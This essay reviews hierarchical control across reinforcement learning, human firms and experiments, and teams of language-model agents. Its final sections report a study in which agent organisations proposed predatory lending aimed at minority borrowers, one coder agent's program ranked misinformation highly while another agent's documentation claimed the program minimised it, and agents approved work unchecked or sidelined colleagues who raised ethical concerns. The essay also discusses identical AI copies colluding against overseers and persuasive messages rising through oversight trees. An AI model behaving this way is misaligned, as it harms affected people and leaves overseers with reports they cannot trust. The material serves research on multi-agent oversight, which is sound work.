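The separation also had drawbacks. The system learned some detours, such as going north from one square when south was better. Each sub-manager also had to learn to carry out every command it might receive, including pointless ones. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that a sub-manager given the task set two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every sub-manager had all the information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze. They were more concerned that the future may depend on details a high-level manager never receives, which can make its task insoluble.

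### A room with two exits

A hierarchy can also lose a lot even when every command is feasible and every controller carries out its task perfectly. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and then walk to a goal. It can't re-enter the room once it has left.

| Exit | Steps to the exit | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Far | 4 | 3 | 7 |

One controller has the subtask "leave the room" and tries to use as few steps as possible, so it takes the near exit. Its parent then finds the shortest route from there, and the journey takes 12 steps. The far exit would add 2 steps inside the room but save 7 outside it.

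Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, has names for the two solutions. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it. The 12-step journey meets this definition. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest total reward that the hierarchy allows. Only the 7-step journey does that, and it requires the room controller to do worse at its own subtask.

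The parent can correct the choice by passing down the value of each exit, which here is a cost of 10 for the near exit and 3 for the far one. The room controller then compares 2 + 10 = 12 with 4 + 3 = 7 and takes the far exit. Like a difference reward, these values let a controller pursue its own score and still improve the total, provided that somebody can calculate them.

But the repaired subtask is harder to reuse. "Leave the room by the shortest route" makes sense whatever the robot has to do next, so the controller can learn it once. The values 10 and 3 apply to only one destination. Suppose the next goal is 1 step from the near exit and 9 from the far one. With the old values, the robot would still take the far exit and need 13 steps, instead of 3 through the near exit. The parent therefore has to send new values for each destination, and the room controller has to learn how to respond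 to them.

Dietterich settles for recursive optimality largely so that different subtasks can reuse the same skill. In one of his examples, a taxi must fetch a passenger and then deliver them, and both subtasks use the same navigation skill. That skill can ignore whether anyone is in the taxi, so there is much less to learn.

Dietterich describes a method by Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin for finding good exit values by trial and error. It starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, updates the guesses and repeats. It reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated solving can take as long as solving the whole problem without a hierarchy. It takes less computation to give the parent a few versions of the subtask with different exit values. In the two-exit room, the parent could choose between "leave by the near exit" and "leave by the far exit". Each of these has only one possible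 end point, and Dietterich notes that the conflict doesn't arise in such cases, which is why earlier researchers had missed it.

A careless definition of a subtask's success can keep a robot from ever reaching its goal, rather than just adding a few steps. Dietterich imagines two adjoining rooms, with the goal in the second and a robot that can walk back through the doors. The first subtask ends when the robot leaves the first room. The second ends when it reaches the goal or leaves the second room. From most squares in the second room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back and forth forever, even though both controllers complete every subtask they start.

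### Nearly perfect obedience

If a subtask has several end points, or exits, a small shortfall in a worker's score can mean a large difference for its manager. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one exit is worth 1 to the worker and another 0.99. A worker that always takes the second exit gets 99% of the possible reward but never ends up where the manager intended.

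In the other examples, a manager couldn't fault the workers on their scores. One worker tries hard to reach its target but wanders off once it can no longer succeed. In another example, two workers do the subtask equally well, but one collects more of the whole system's reward along the way.

Jonsson and colleagues give two conditions that rule out these cases. As a worker's score approaches the maximum, both the places where it ends up and the outside reward it collects must approach those of a perfect worker. They prove that under these conditions the two levels can learn at the same time, and that the number of attempts needed has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the number of high-level states, such as rooms.

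The tests used simulated buildings whose rooms had nine squares each. An ordinary learner became too slow in buildings of 11 by 11 rooms, while the hierarchical learner handled 18 by 18. In smaller buildings, though, the hierarchical learner needed more attempts than the ordinary one before it could certify its answer.

In every case known to satisfy the conditions, the best way of doing a subtask always leads to the same end point. Many real assignments aren't like that. For example, a division can cut its costs by 10% in dozens of ways, some of them ruinous for other divisions.

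### When every level is learning

A manager's experience can go out of date as its workers improve. Early in training, the command "go to the next room" may leave a robot stuck against a wall, but later the same command may work every time. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, explains that the parts of a hierarchy depend on each other, so learning in one part changes the problem for the rest.

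This is awkward for methods that learn repeatedly from stored attempts. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) discusses an earlier method that replaces the recorded subgoal with one that would explain what the worker did. The manager then learns about the substitute, but not directly about the subgoal it set.

Another way to avoid the problem is to train one level at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a system called Puppeteer that trains only the orchestrator, using the team's result as its reward, and leaves the language-model subagents unchanged. The orchestrator can then learn to direct a stable team, but the team's skills limit how much the orchestrator can improve.

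Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a manager and a worker can converge while learning at the same time. The proof requires finite sets of situations, goals and actions, enough exploration, and a worker that updates its estimates much faster than its manager. The worker then has time to adapt to each change in the manager's commands. In a small grid world, the hierarchy eventually earned as much reward as an ordinary learner. Making the manager learn faster helped at first, but learning too fast could keep the system from finding the best policy.

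They show that the two levels end up in a Nash equilibrium, which can still be bad for the system as a whole. If the only command available in the two-exit room were "leave the room", with a reward for leaving quickly, both levels would settle on the 12-step journey.

Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied trees with many workers, some of which also had sub-managers. They warn that badly chosen rewards can make sub-managers compete with each other. In their method, a worker's reward depends on how much better the outcome was for the controller above it than that controller had predicted. The worker doesn't directly receive its own reward from the environment.

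One of their tests, which resembles the four workers and their shortcuts, has ten agents gather resources on a grid. An agent can consume a resource to raise its own reward, or deliver it to a fixed place to make the episode last longer, which gives the agents more time to collect rewards. The table shows the average return for different ways of rewarding the workers.

| What the workers' reward includes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
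|---|---|---|---|
| The manager's result compared with its prediction | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| The same, plus the worker's own reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Only the worker's own reward | 565 | 446 | 375 |

In the hard version, letting workers count their own reward directly ruined the result, even when they also received the manager's signal. But Manenti and Iannelli found that some outside reward for the worker sped up learning. The findings are compatible because Manenti and Iannelli's worker received part of the reward for the whole task, whereas the foraging agents received their own shares.

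Sub-managers needed more detail. In a second task, seven robots explored an area under a manager and several sub-managers. The average return fell from 121 to 67 when the sub-managers' rewards no longer included the results of individual workers. The signal from the top was the same for every worker in a group, so a sub-manager couldn't use it to tell which of its commands had worked. (Whether the workers' rewards included their own results made little difference here.)

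The sub-managers helped only when the method regrouped robots under them as the robots moved. When the researchers fixed the groups at the start of each episode, the return was 82, no better than the 96 from a tree with no sub-managers. Marzi and colleagues also prove that their rewards agree with the overall objective, but the proof assumes that the other levels stay fixed while one changes, and in the experiments all levels learned at once.

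### Sticking to a subtask for too long

In most of these systems, a manager waits for a subtask to end before choosing another. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, examine what this commitment costs. (A semi-Markov process is one in which a single decision can last for several time steps.) They separate two kinds of loss:

- *Execution suboptimality* is the loss from carrying on with a subtask after something else has become better.
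- *Policy suboptimality* is the loss from having trained a manager to make choices that suit a system without second thoughts.

The room with two exits shows both. Suppose the manager can now choose either exit, but the robot's first step towards the far one sometimes triggers a shutter, which lengthens the route beyond that exit from 3 steps to 20. The journey then takes 24 steps if the robot carries on, and 14 if it turns back to the near exit, 3 steps away.

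If the shutter falls 10% of the time, the far exit is better whether or not the robot can turn back. The journey averages 7.7 steps if it can and 8.7 if it can't, so the execution loss is 1 step. If the shutter falls half the time, the far exit averages 15.5 steps with commitment and 10.5 without. A manager trained with commitment therefore learns to choose the near exit, which takes 12 steps. Letting it reconsider after training doesn't help, because nothing unexpected happens on the way to the near exit. The policy loss is the difference between 12 and 10.5, or 1.5 steps.

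Liu and Jing's own grid example has both losses at once. These are the average numbers of steps to the goal:

| Manager trained for | Robot finishes each subtask | Manager reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing each subtask | 12 | 11 |
| Reconsidering at every step | 14 | 8 |

The worst result comes from a manager that expects to be able to change its mind and then can't.

Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering at every step is at least as good as any other schedule if four conditions hold. Rewards must have a limit, and the task must always have some minimum chance of ending. The manager's policy must be the best one for the schedule it was trained on, with the other policies fixed. The tree must either have only two levels or let the higher controller choose directly from everything its descendants can choose. Without this last condition, reconsidering can make things worse,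 because the controllers in between pursue their own rewards and each new decision at the top gives them another chance to do so. A company whose head office can only give orders to division managers would fail this condition.

The experiments mostly support the theory. In a simulated building with four rooms, a random event sometimes moved the program to a neighbouring square or to a random square anywhere in the building. These are the average steps to the goal when the chance of an event was one in three:

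| Random event | Subtasks available | Finishes each subtask | Reconsiders after training | Also trained for reconsidering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring square | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Neighbouring square | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Any square | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Any square | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Both changes lowered the average in all twelve settings that Liu and Jing tried, although results varied a lot between trained policies. Outside this building, reconsidering raised the success rate of a simulated four-legged robot from 49% to 72% in an environment with random disturbances, but by only 2 to 3 percentage points in three other robot tasks. Training for reconsidering improved the score on a simulated running task by 0.5% in one setting and 7% in another, both small compared with the variation between runs.

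Letting the manager reconsider throughout training worked badly, though, because constant interruptions disrupt the workers' learning. The more successful method let workers finish their subtasks during training, but used the resulting experience to train a manager that would later reconsider at every step.

In these simulations, a manager can check the situation at every step without extra messages. In a tree of separate people or programs, each check would require a report from below, and information hiding is meant to avoid such reports. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests a compromise for drones and communication networks, in which events such as a low battery or a shrinking safety margin prompt the higher controller to decide again.

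### From simulated rewards to instructions in words

The arithmetic of the two exits doesn't depend on how a controller learned its job, so it applies equally to a person or a language model that faithfully minimises the wrong count of steps. Other results are harder to transfer, because the designers of the simulations wrote the reward and could calculate how far each result fell short of it. *ARCANE* (2025), a framework for aligning AI agents with people's preferences, assumes that what people want is only partly observable and that workers may optimise a stand-in that differs from it. We can't learn how large that difference is from a simulation with a known reward.

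It also can't be used to estimate how often agents misunderstand instructions. In feudal learning, a command starts out as an arbitrary signal. The sub-manager learns what it requires through rewards, and Dayan and Hinton treat the command's meaning as only its effect on the sub-manager's choices. A language-model agent starts work with an interpretation of "tidy up the database" that may differ from what the orchestrator meant. The two may never have trained together, and the agent may do the task only once, whereas Manenti and Iannelli's hierarchy trained for 5,000 episodes.

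Checking the work is also much easier in a maze, where the program can compare the robot's position with the subgoal. An orchestrator often has to rely on the subagent's account of what it did, and none of these experiments includes a worker that can misreport its work.

Using text doesn't remove all these differences. *SCOPE* (2025) trains a manager and an employee in text-based worlds, but it still optimises the manager for how often the pair reaches a known final goal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats feudal learning as a forerunner of delegation between AI agents, but points out that hierarchical learning has no explicit way to handle a lower-level policy's failure. The robot in a maze can try again after failing, but an agent that has deleted the wrong database may not be able to.

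## Evidence from human organisations and laboratory groups

People can lie to their managers and misunderstand orders, so experiments with people can test parts of the theory that a maze leaves out. But most of these experiments are small and involve at most one level of reporting, so they provide little evidence about deep trees.

### Groves's rule against profit sharing

In theory, Groves's rule is better than profit sharing because it makes honesty a manager's best choice whatever the other managers report. *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) compared the two schemes by testing them on 198 students and employees of a German technical university.

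The participants played division managers in anonymous pairs that stayed together for ten rounds. A computer played head office and had 120 units of a resource to divide between the two divisions. Each round had the same steps:

1. Each manager privately learned how productive their division was, on a scale from 1.4 to 2.1.
2. Each manager reported a figure to head office.
3. Head office gave both divisions 60 units if the reports were equal. Otherwise, the division with the higher report got 80 units, or 100 if the gap was more than 0.3.
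4. Under profit sharing, each manager earned a tenth of the two divisions' actual profits. Under Groves's rule, each earned a tenth of their own division's actual profit plus the profit implied by the other manager's report.

Under this version of Groves's rule, a manager who exaggerates raises the other manager's pay. Suppose both divisions have a true productivity of 1.8:

| Reports | Pay of manager 1 | Pay of manager 2 |
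|---|---|---|
| Both report 1.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Manager 1 reports 1.8, manager 2 reports 2.1 | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| Both report 2.1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The divisions earn a total of 84 in every row, so the extra pay comes out of head office's share. Both managers would gain from a pact to report 2.1. But if manager 2 keeps to the pact, manager 1 earns more by breaking it, so standard theory predicts that such pacts will fail.

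In some sessions, the pairs could chat anonymously for a few minutes before reporting. In one version of the Groves sessions, each participant also had a 10% chance of an audit in each round and lost that round's pay if the audit found a false report.

| Scheme | Honest reports | Average overstatement | Loss to head office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit sharing, no chat | 49% | 0.03 | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing, chat | 73% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
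| Groves, no chat | 44% | 0.06 | 3.03 |
| Groves, chat | 22% | 0.21 | 4.15 |
| Groves, chat and audits | 64% | 0.09 | 2.04 |

The last column shows how much less head office kept per round, after paying the managers, than it would have if both had reported honestly. It would then have kept about 68 points, so it lost about 6% in the worst case and 1% in the best.

Chat helped under profit sharing because the managers had a coordination problem. If both exaggerate by the same amount, head office still divides the resource correctly, but if only one exaggerates, everyone loses. Pairs with chat found a workable combination of reports in 75% of cases, compared with only 30% for pairs without it.

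Under Groves's rule, the managers used the chat to form pacts against head office. Participants who had agreed to misreport did so 236 times out of 247, and 23 times out of 24 in the last round, when nobody could retaliate. They told each other the truth in 259 of 271 messages about their own productivity, and used what they learned to send false reports to head office. Audits made false reports less common, but participants still kept 119 of 126 agreements to misreport, and the loss in the table excludes what the audits would cost.

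The result is less damaging to Groves's rule when managers can't talk. Without chat, head office's loss did not differ significantly between the two schemes (p = 0.152). Many of the false reports in those sessions probably came from confusion, since only 63% of participants could say afterwards that honesty was their best choice.

The experiment's design also favoured profit sharing. The managers had no work to do beyond reporting, so they couldn't free-ride on each other's effort, which is the main drawback of firm-wide pay in Friebel and Raith's model.

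The version of Groves's rule described earlier, which adds a charge, would not have removed the temptation to collude. With that charge, the two managers in the example would each get 2.2 if both reported honestly, 1.0 if both reported 2.1, and 3.8 if both reported 1.4. They would therefore have a reason to agree to understate their productivity.

### What companies pay division managers for

Arnold and colleagues note that companies don't use Groves's rule, and they think collusion helps to explain why. But companies do link managers' pay to results outside their own division. In *Managerial Compensation in Multi-division Firms*, Alok and Gopalan (2016) matched pay records with division accounts for 708 American firms, for a total of over 4,000 yearly observations of division managers. Managers' pay was 0.31% higher for each extra percentage point of return on assets in their own division,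 and 0.22% higher for each extra point in the rest of the firm.

Managers' pay was more strongly linked to the performance of other divisions when the divisions were in related businesses, as would be expected if firms want managers to consider spillovers. But the incentive was small. A manager got about 84 cents more for every extra $1,000 of profit in their own division. The sample includes only managers who were among their firm's five best-paid executives.

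Managers' pay might instead be linked across divisions because managers share out windfalls among themselves. A windfall in one division of a conglomerate does raise managers' pay in the others, especially where shareholders have little control. But Alok and Gopalan found a stronger link in better-governed firms, which suggests otherwise. Pay may well be linked for both reasons.

Bouwens, Hofmann and van Lent (2017), in *Performance Measures and Intra-Firm Spillovers*, asked 122 business unit managers how their firms evaluated them and how much their units and others in the firm affected each other. Firms relied most on firm-wide measures when a unit both affected other units and was affected by them. Among units heavily affected by others, firms put about 50 percentage points more weight on firm-wide measures for those with the greatest effect on other units than for those with the least.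 They also put about 17 points more weight on specific measures, such as project milestones or cost control. In the paper's model, the two kinds of measure complement each other. Firm-wide measures make managers take account of their effects on other units but expose their pay to events they can't control, while specific measures cover part of the managers' own work with less noise.

These two studies show what firms do but don't test whether it works. An unusually large case at Continental Airlines provides evidence on that question. In February 1995, the airline promised all 35,000 of its hourly employees a monthly bonus if the whole company met a performance goal. Such a bonus invites free-riding, but Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, found that performance improved. According to the study's 2000 version, they compared airports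 where workers could earn the bonus with airports where they could not. They explain the improvement by the fact that employees worked in small autonomous groups and monitored each other.

So firm-wide pay can work despite free-riding, at least where colleagues can see who is slacking. But the study compared Continental's firm-wide bonus only with no bonus, so we can't tell from it whether a bonus for each airport's own results would have served the airline better.

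### Reading a case from one department

The managers in the budgeting experiment knew when they were misreporting, but a manager can also send a one-sided report in good faith. In 1958, DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon published a short study of 23 executives from one manufacturing company, who had all read the same long case about a steel firm. The researchers asked each executive to name the firm's most important problem, the one a new president should deal with first.

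Five of the six sales executives named a sales problem, compared with five of the other 17 executives. Three of the five outside sales worked in accounting, in jobs that involved analysing product profitability. Four of the five production executives named a problem of organisation. The executives had nothing to gain from a biased answer and were asked to take a president's view, but most of those in sales and production gave the answer one might expect from their department.

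Later studies make this look less like a fixed habit of mind. Walsh's replication, *Selectivity and selective perception*, measured managers' whole work histories and their beliefs about business, and did not find the managers so narrow. *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995), a field study of top executives, found that experience in a particular function had no effect on which changes they noticed in their organisation's environment.

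*The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) repeated Dearborn and Simon's study and Walsh's, and concluded that the two had produced different results because they used different procedures. Managers who were encouraged to identify more problems took a broader view. Dearborn and Simon had asked for a single problem, which forces people to choose and may lead them to pick what they know best.

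This suggests an easy precaution for any tree, which is for controllers to ask subordinates for every problem they see, including those that fall on other branches. A subordinate asked for "the main issue" may report only its own speciality, even if it has noticed the spillovers too. Asking for every problem makes reports longer. The experiments don't show whether managers would mention such spillovers when doing so could hurt their own department.

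### A supply chain with one goal

In the *beer distribution game*, the players share a goal and still do badly. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and the team tries to keep its total cost low. Each case of beer in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Every week, each player sees the orders from the player below and decides how much to order from the player above. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. The players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

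Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week for the rest of the game. John Sterman of MIT analysed 11 games in a 1989 paper. The teams' costs averaged $2,028, about ten times the $204 that a simple, well-tuned ordering rule would have achieved. The increase of four cases a week grew as it passed up the chain, and the factory's orders reached an average peak of 32.

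In the beer distribution game, the retailer's stock falls when customers start to buy more, so the retailer orders extra to refill it. The wholesaler can't tell this one-off refill from a lasting rise in demand and orders even more. Because deliveries are slow, stocks keep falling for a while and everyone orders again. Later, all the beer arrives at once and orders collapse. Afterwards, many players blamed wild swings in customer demand, which had never happened.

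Missing information only partly explains the swings in orders. Sterman found that players gave too little weight to beer they had already ordered but not yet received, although they could have kept track of it. In later experiments, Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue told players in advance how customer demand would vary, and the swings still grew along the chain. They became smaller when players could see each other's stocks, but didn't disappear.

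The players in the game form a chain, not a tree. No player has authority over another or divides a task, and no common ancestor could tell everyone what customers are buying. The game therefore can't show whether a good root would fix the problem. The closest match in a tree is a single path from a worker to the root, where each controller sees only its neighbour's requests and has to guess the reason for them. Partially nested information, the condition from the theory of teams, would remove the need to guess.

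### Does the evidence carry over to AI?

Some AI safety researchers hope to answer hard questions by *problem factorisation*, splitting a question into parts small enough for separate workers to answer with little context. In HCH, a scheme proposed by Paul Christiano, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves. Each copy can consult further copies, forming a potentially endless tree. In practice, the copies would be AI models trained to imitate the person. How well we can judge whether this would work depends partly on how much we can learn about such a tree from human groups.

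The research organisation Ought had participants work on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each person spent a few minutes on a puzzle, wrote down their thoughts in a shared document, and passed it to the next person. By one participant's account, most people spent their turn catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually, someone would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

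This is weak evidence against trees in general, because the relay was another chain, in which nobody could ask an earlier participant what a note meant, and the time limit was tight. At least one researcher who was more hopeful about factorisation had predicted the failure. He or she guessed that a hard puzzle would need over 1,500 people with ten minutes each, and expected better results from turns of half an hour.

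Sceptics can find more evidence in ordinary work. A business owner and a lawyer together usually write a worse contract than an owner who also knows the law, because each lacks knowledge that the other finds hard to put into words. Ten engineers can design something that none of them could design alone, but they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps. Replacing them with a hundred engineers who each have a tenth of the time would probably ruin the project. These are impressions from working life, not measurements, and there are plenty of counterexamples, such as production lines. The dispute is about whether most hard problems can be divided as cleanly as car assembly.

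Those who are more optimistic about AI trees point to several differences from a human bureaucracy:

- Copies of one model have no careers to advance and no departments to defend, so they should have less office politics.
- A designer can work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy. In a company, each new employee has to learn it.
- An AI tree can be far larger than any company, which may allow strategies that no company could try.

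The last point is the weakest, since human bureaucracies don't seem to improve as they grow. Anyone who expects this to change at an enormous size needs to explain why.

The theory of teams shows that controllers with the same goal can do badly when they see different things, and the beer game shows this happening with people. Many economic models of firms instead attribute much of the expense of coordination to people's different interests.

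The experience of one shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic also suggests that honest people with similar aims still need good messages. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked, but would pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, a rate that reflected the expected harm to all the housemates. They trusted each other to report their risks truthfully, so the charge was meant to show each person the expected harm to the others, not to catch cheats. Once it was in place, most of the negotiation stopped.

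A tree of well-meaning copies can also go wrong without politics. An agent near the bottom might ignore its question and reply with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. The controllers above would pass this on if they found it convincing, whether or not it was true. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would reach the top. This is only an argument so far, and it would be less of a worry if controllers could check claims by experiment along the way.

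The human evidence about careers and bonuses therefore seems the least likely to transfer to AI agents, and the evidence about missing context the most likely. A copy that receives only "cut costs by 10%" lacks the rest of the context, just as a person would. Collusion could even be easier among identical agents. Two strangers in Germany needed only a few minutes of chat to agree on a false report, and copies of one model might reach the same idea without talking.

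### Does distortion grow faster than depth?

*Recursive Middle Manager Hell*, an online essay about AI automation, takes up an earlier essay's conjecture that each new layer of management in a large company does more harm than the last. The chief executive sees whether the company makes money, and the workers see whether the product works. Managers in between are judged mostly by how they look to the manager above. If there are three layers of these managers, those in the middle layer deal only with other managers.

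The essay's conjecture is that this problem reinforces itself. Managers who are good at looking successful get promoted, then promote people like themselves. Soon honest managers have to exaggerate too, because everyone assumes that reports are inflated. According to the essay, the resulting misalignment is worse than "linear in the depth of the hierarchy".

Simple arithmetic doesn't settle whether this is right. If each of five levels inflates a figure by 10%, the total inflation is 61%, more than five times 10%. But if each level loses 10% of the relevant facts it receives, the top is missing 41% of them, less than five times 10%. A fixed error at each level is therefore not enough for the conjecture to hold. Adding levels must make the existing ones less honest.

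The evidence for that is anecdotal. In one case, a manager at Google recommended a project because it would look good for an employee's career. In another, two teams at Spotify discovered that they were building overlapping tools, and both carried on for about another year. Both stories are believable, but neither compares a deep hierarchy with a shallow one. The budgeting experiment had only one level of reporting, so it doesn't test this either. A proper test would give the same task to hierarchies of different depths and compare what people at the top are told with what happened at the bottom.

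Removing layers has drawbacks too. Suppose a factory wants to make a product blue because that is easier, the marketing team wants it red because red sells, and the warehouse wants it smaller so it stacks better. None of the three can weigh all the effects, and the decision is too minor for the chief executive. A middle manager over all three, their lowest common ancestor in the hierarchy, could settle it. Without that manager, either the chief executive has to settle every such dispute or the team that pushes hardest gets its way.

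*Recursive Middle Manager Hell* offers its ideas about AI with low confidence. In its examples, one AI system writes job applications or grant proposals and another assesses them, so there are only two automated stages. It leaves open whether long chains without a person in them will become common, and which of the conjecture's assumptions would hold for AI. The assumption about promotion looks doubtful for a subagent that exists for one task. It would be more plausible if developers kept the agents whose reports pleased their supervisors and discarded the rest.

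AI might also make hierarchies shallower. A manager replying to the essay suggested that a director who can now oversee about six teams might oversee twelve if language models took over the status reports and some of the meetings. But doubling every controller's subordinates from six to twelve would remove only one level in an organisation with 1,296 workers, reducing the levels of controllers above them from four to three.

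## Experiments with organisations of language-model agents

When a human team does badly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the people or how they divide the work. Language models make this easier to test, because researchers can give the same task to a single agent and to a team of agents that all run on the same model. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, the AI company where most of the researchers work. The teams, which they call AI organisations, did more for the client's business than a single agent did but followed ethical guidelines less closely.

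The agents in each organisation worked towards a common goal, and none had customers of its own to favour. The experiment therefore mainly tests what happens when controllers with the same goal divide a task.

### A consultancy and a software team

Ten of the 12 tasks take place in a consultancy. A client asks for help with a goal, such as raising a bank's profits or cutting a hospital's costs, and the agents write a proposal. Shen and colleagues based each scenario on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. The bank scenario draws on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million over lending that charged minority borrowers higher rates and fees.

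The consultancy has managers who oversee work, specialists in areas such as cost analysis, and interns who do single jobs such as searching the web. At every turn, each agent can email the agents on its contact list. A communications director turns the contributions into a proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and has to imagine a discussion among them before it writes, so role-playing alone is less likely to explain any difference.

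In the software team, a project manager reads the requirements, splits the work and assigns the parts to coders through tickets. The coders share one codebase. Each must ask another coder to approve finished work, and these requests are the only communication between coders. The team has two tasks:

- A news recommender has to pick the 50 articles that will get the most views, from a set that includes fake news. Shen and colleagues gave the fake articles more views on average.
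- A treatment program has to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

Each result gets a business score and an ethics score. Software is scored by running it on new data. Views and treatment costs determine its business score, while misinformation and missed sepsis cases determine its ethics score. For the consultancy, language models from several companies grade each proposal from 1 to 7. The ethics rubric comes from Anthropic's constitution, a published document that the company trains its Claude models to follow, so the rubric measures how well agents follow their developer's own standard.

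The business rubric penalises a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, even when the original request was harmful. We therefore shouldn't read much into business scores rising as ethics scores fall. The drop in ethics scores is more informative.

### The size of the gap

In the bank scenario, the client mentions that its most profitable borrowers are often lower-income households and people from certain minority communities, who extend their loans and pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these borrowers and proposed products to improve customers' finances. An organisation of agents proposed finding these borrowers by zip code, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and sending refinancing offers to anyone who seemed about to pay off a loan. It also proposed documents to defend the scheme to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that,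 on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Across the ten consultancy scenarios, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than organisations on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of this gap comes from refusals, which single agents make more often and which scored 6.86 on average. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap was still 2.27 points. The single agents' remaining proposals averaged 5.75, so the organisations' proposals averaged about 3.5.

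Language models might also rate proposals more highly for cautious wording. To check this, Shen and colleagues asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them what kind of system had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if the client carried out the proposal, regardless of how cautiously it was worded.

| Average ethics rating (0 to 1) | Single agent | Organisation |
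|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Language-model graders, same proposals | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Human raters found a gap in the same direction, though somewhat smaller. Removing the 14 refusals from the sample hardly changed it (0.70 against 0.38). But only one person rated each proposal, and each person saw only two or three scenarios, so it is hard to tell a harsh rater from a bad set of proposals. The raters were online workers with no special training in ethics.

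The gaps were smaller in the software tasks, at about 0.14 for the news recommender and 0.15 for sepsis, against 0.48 for the consultancy on the same scale. These scores don't depend on anyone's judgement, but they can still mislead. Shen and colleagues sorted the sepsis programs by method, using runs with a later model. Most single agents had written a simple prompt, and their programs tended to treat every patient. Organisations more often included worked examples, which let the program treat patients selectively. A program that treats everyone never misses a case, so a perfect ethics score may result from a crude program as much as from concern for patients.

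### How the ethics goal got lost

Shen and colleagues looked through the transcripts for explanations. In the software team, the project manager knew about both goals but sometimes left one out of the tickets it wrote. In one run, the coder responsible for the evaluation script received no instructions about misinformation and came up with a strategy that maximised it. This is the fault described in the first section, in which an instruction loses a constraint as it passes down the hierarchy.

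The coder then asked a colleague for approval. That colleague had written a more balanced ranking method for the same system, so it had presumably thought about misinformation. It still approved the work without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and approved the ticket without checking whether the new code contradicted their own.

In another run, one agent wrote documentation saying the program would minimise misinformation, while a different agent wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. The coder may have misunderstood what the list was for rather than traded honesty for views, since putting the most misleading articles first would make sense in a queue for fact-checkers.

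In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, kept working while others raised ethical concerns about the whole request. Agents who hadn't considered ethics often ignored emails from those who had and left them out of later conversations. The communications director then heard mostly from agents who were willing to take part.

This filtering can change the result even if every agent is equally scrupulous. Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time. A single agent then produces a proposal in half the runs. In an organisation of ten such agents, about five refuse and the others carry on, so the client nearly always gets a proposal. Filtering out refusals can't explain the whole gap, since most of it remains without refusals, but milder objections could disappear in the same way.

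When a colleague suggested something unethical, some agents recognised the problem but added caveats or compliance measures instead of objecting, and left the suggestion in. A single agent given the same request would drop the idea and propose something else. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness, because developers train these models to accommodate requests, including requests from each other.

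### Structure mattered less than the model

Changing the consultancy's design made little difference to the problem. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions, with 3 to 16 agents, different mixtures of specialists and generalists, and different rules about who could email whom. Some were hierarchies, some were flat, some had a central hub, and some had random connections. Hierarchies and hubs slightly lowered both the business and the ethics scores. The clearest influence on the ethics score was the share of agents that the researchers had told to ignore ethics.

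In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, team size made little difference to ethics scores once there was more than one agent. Teams of two, four and eight all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85, while single agents scored about 0.95.

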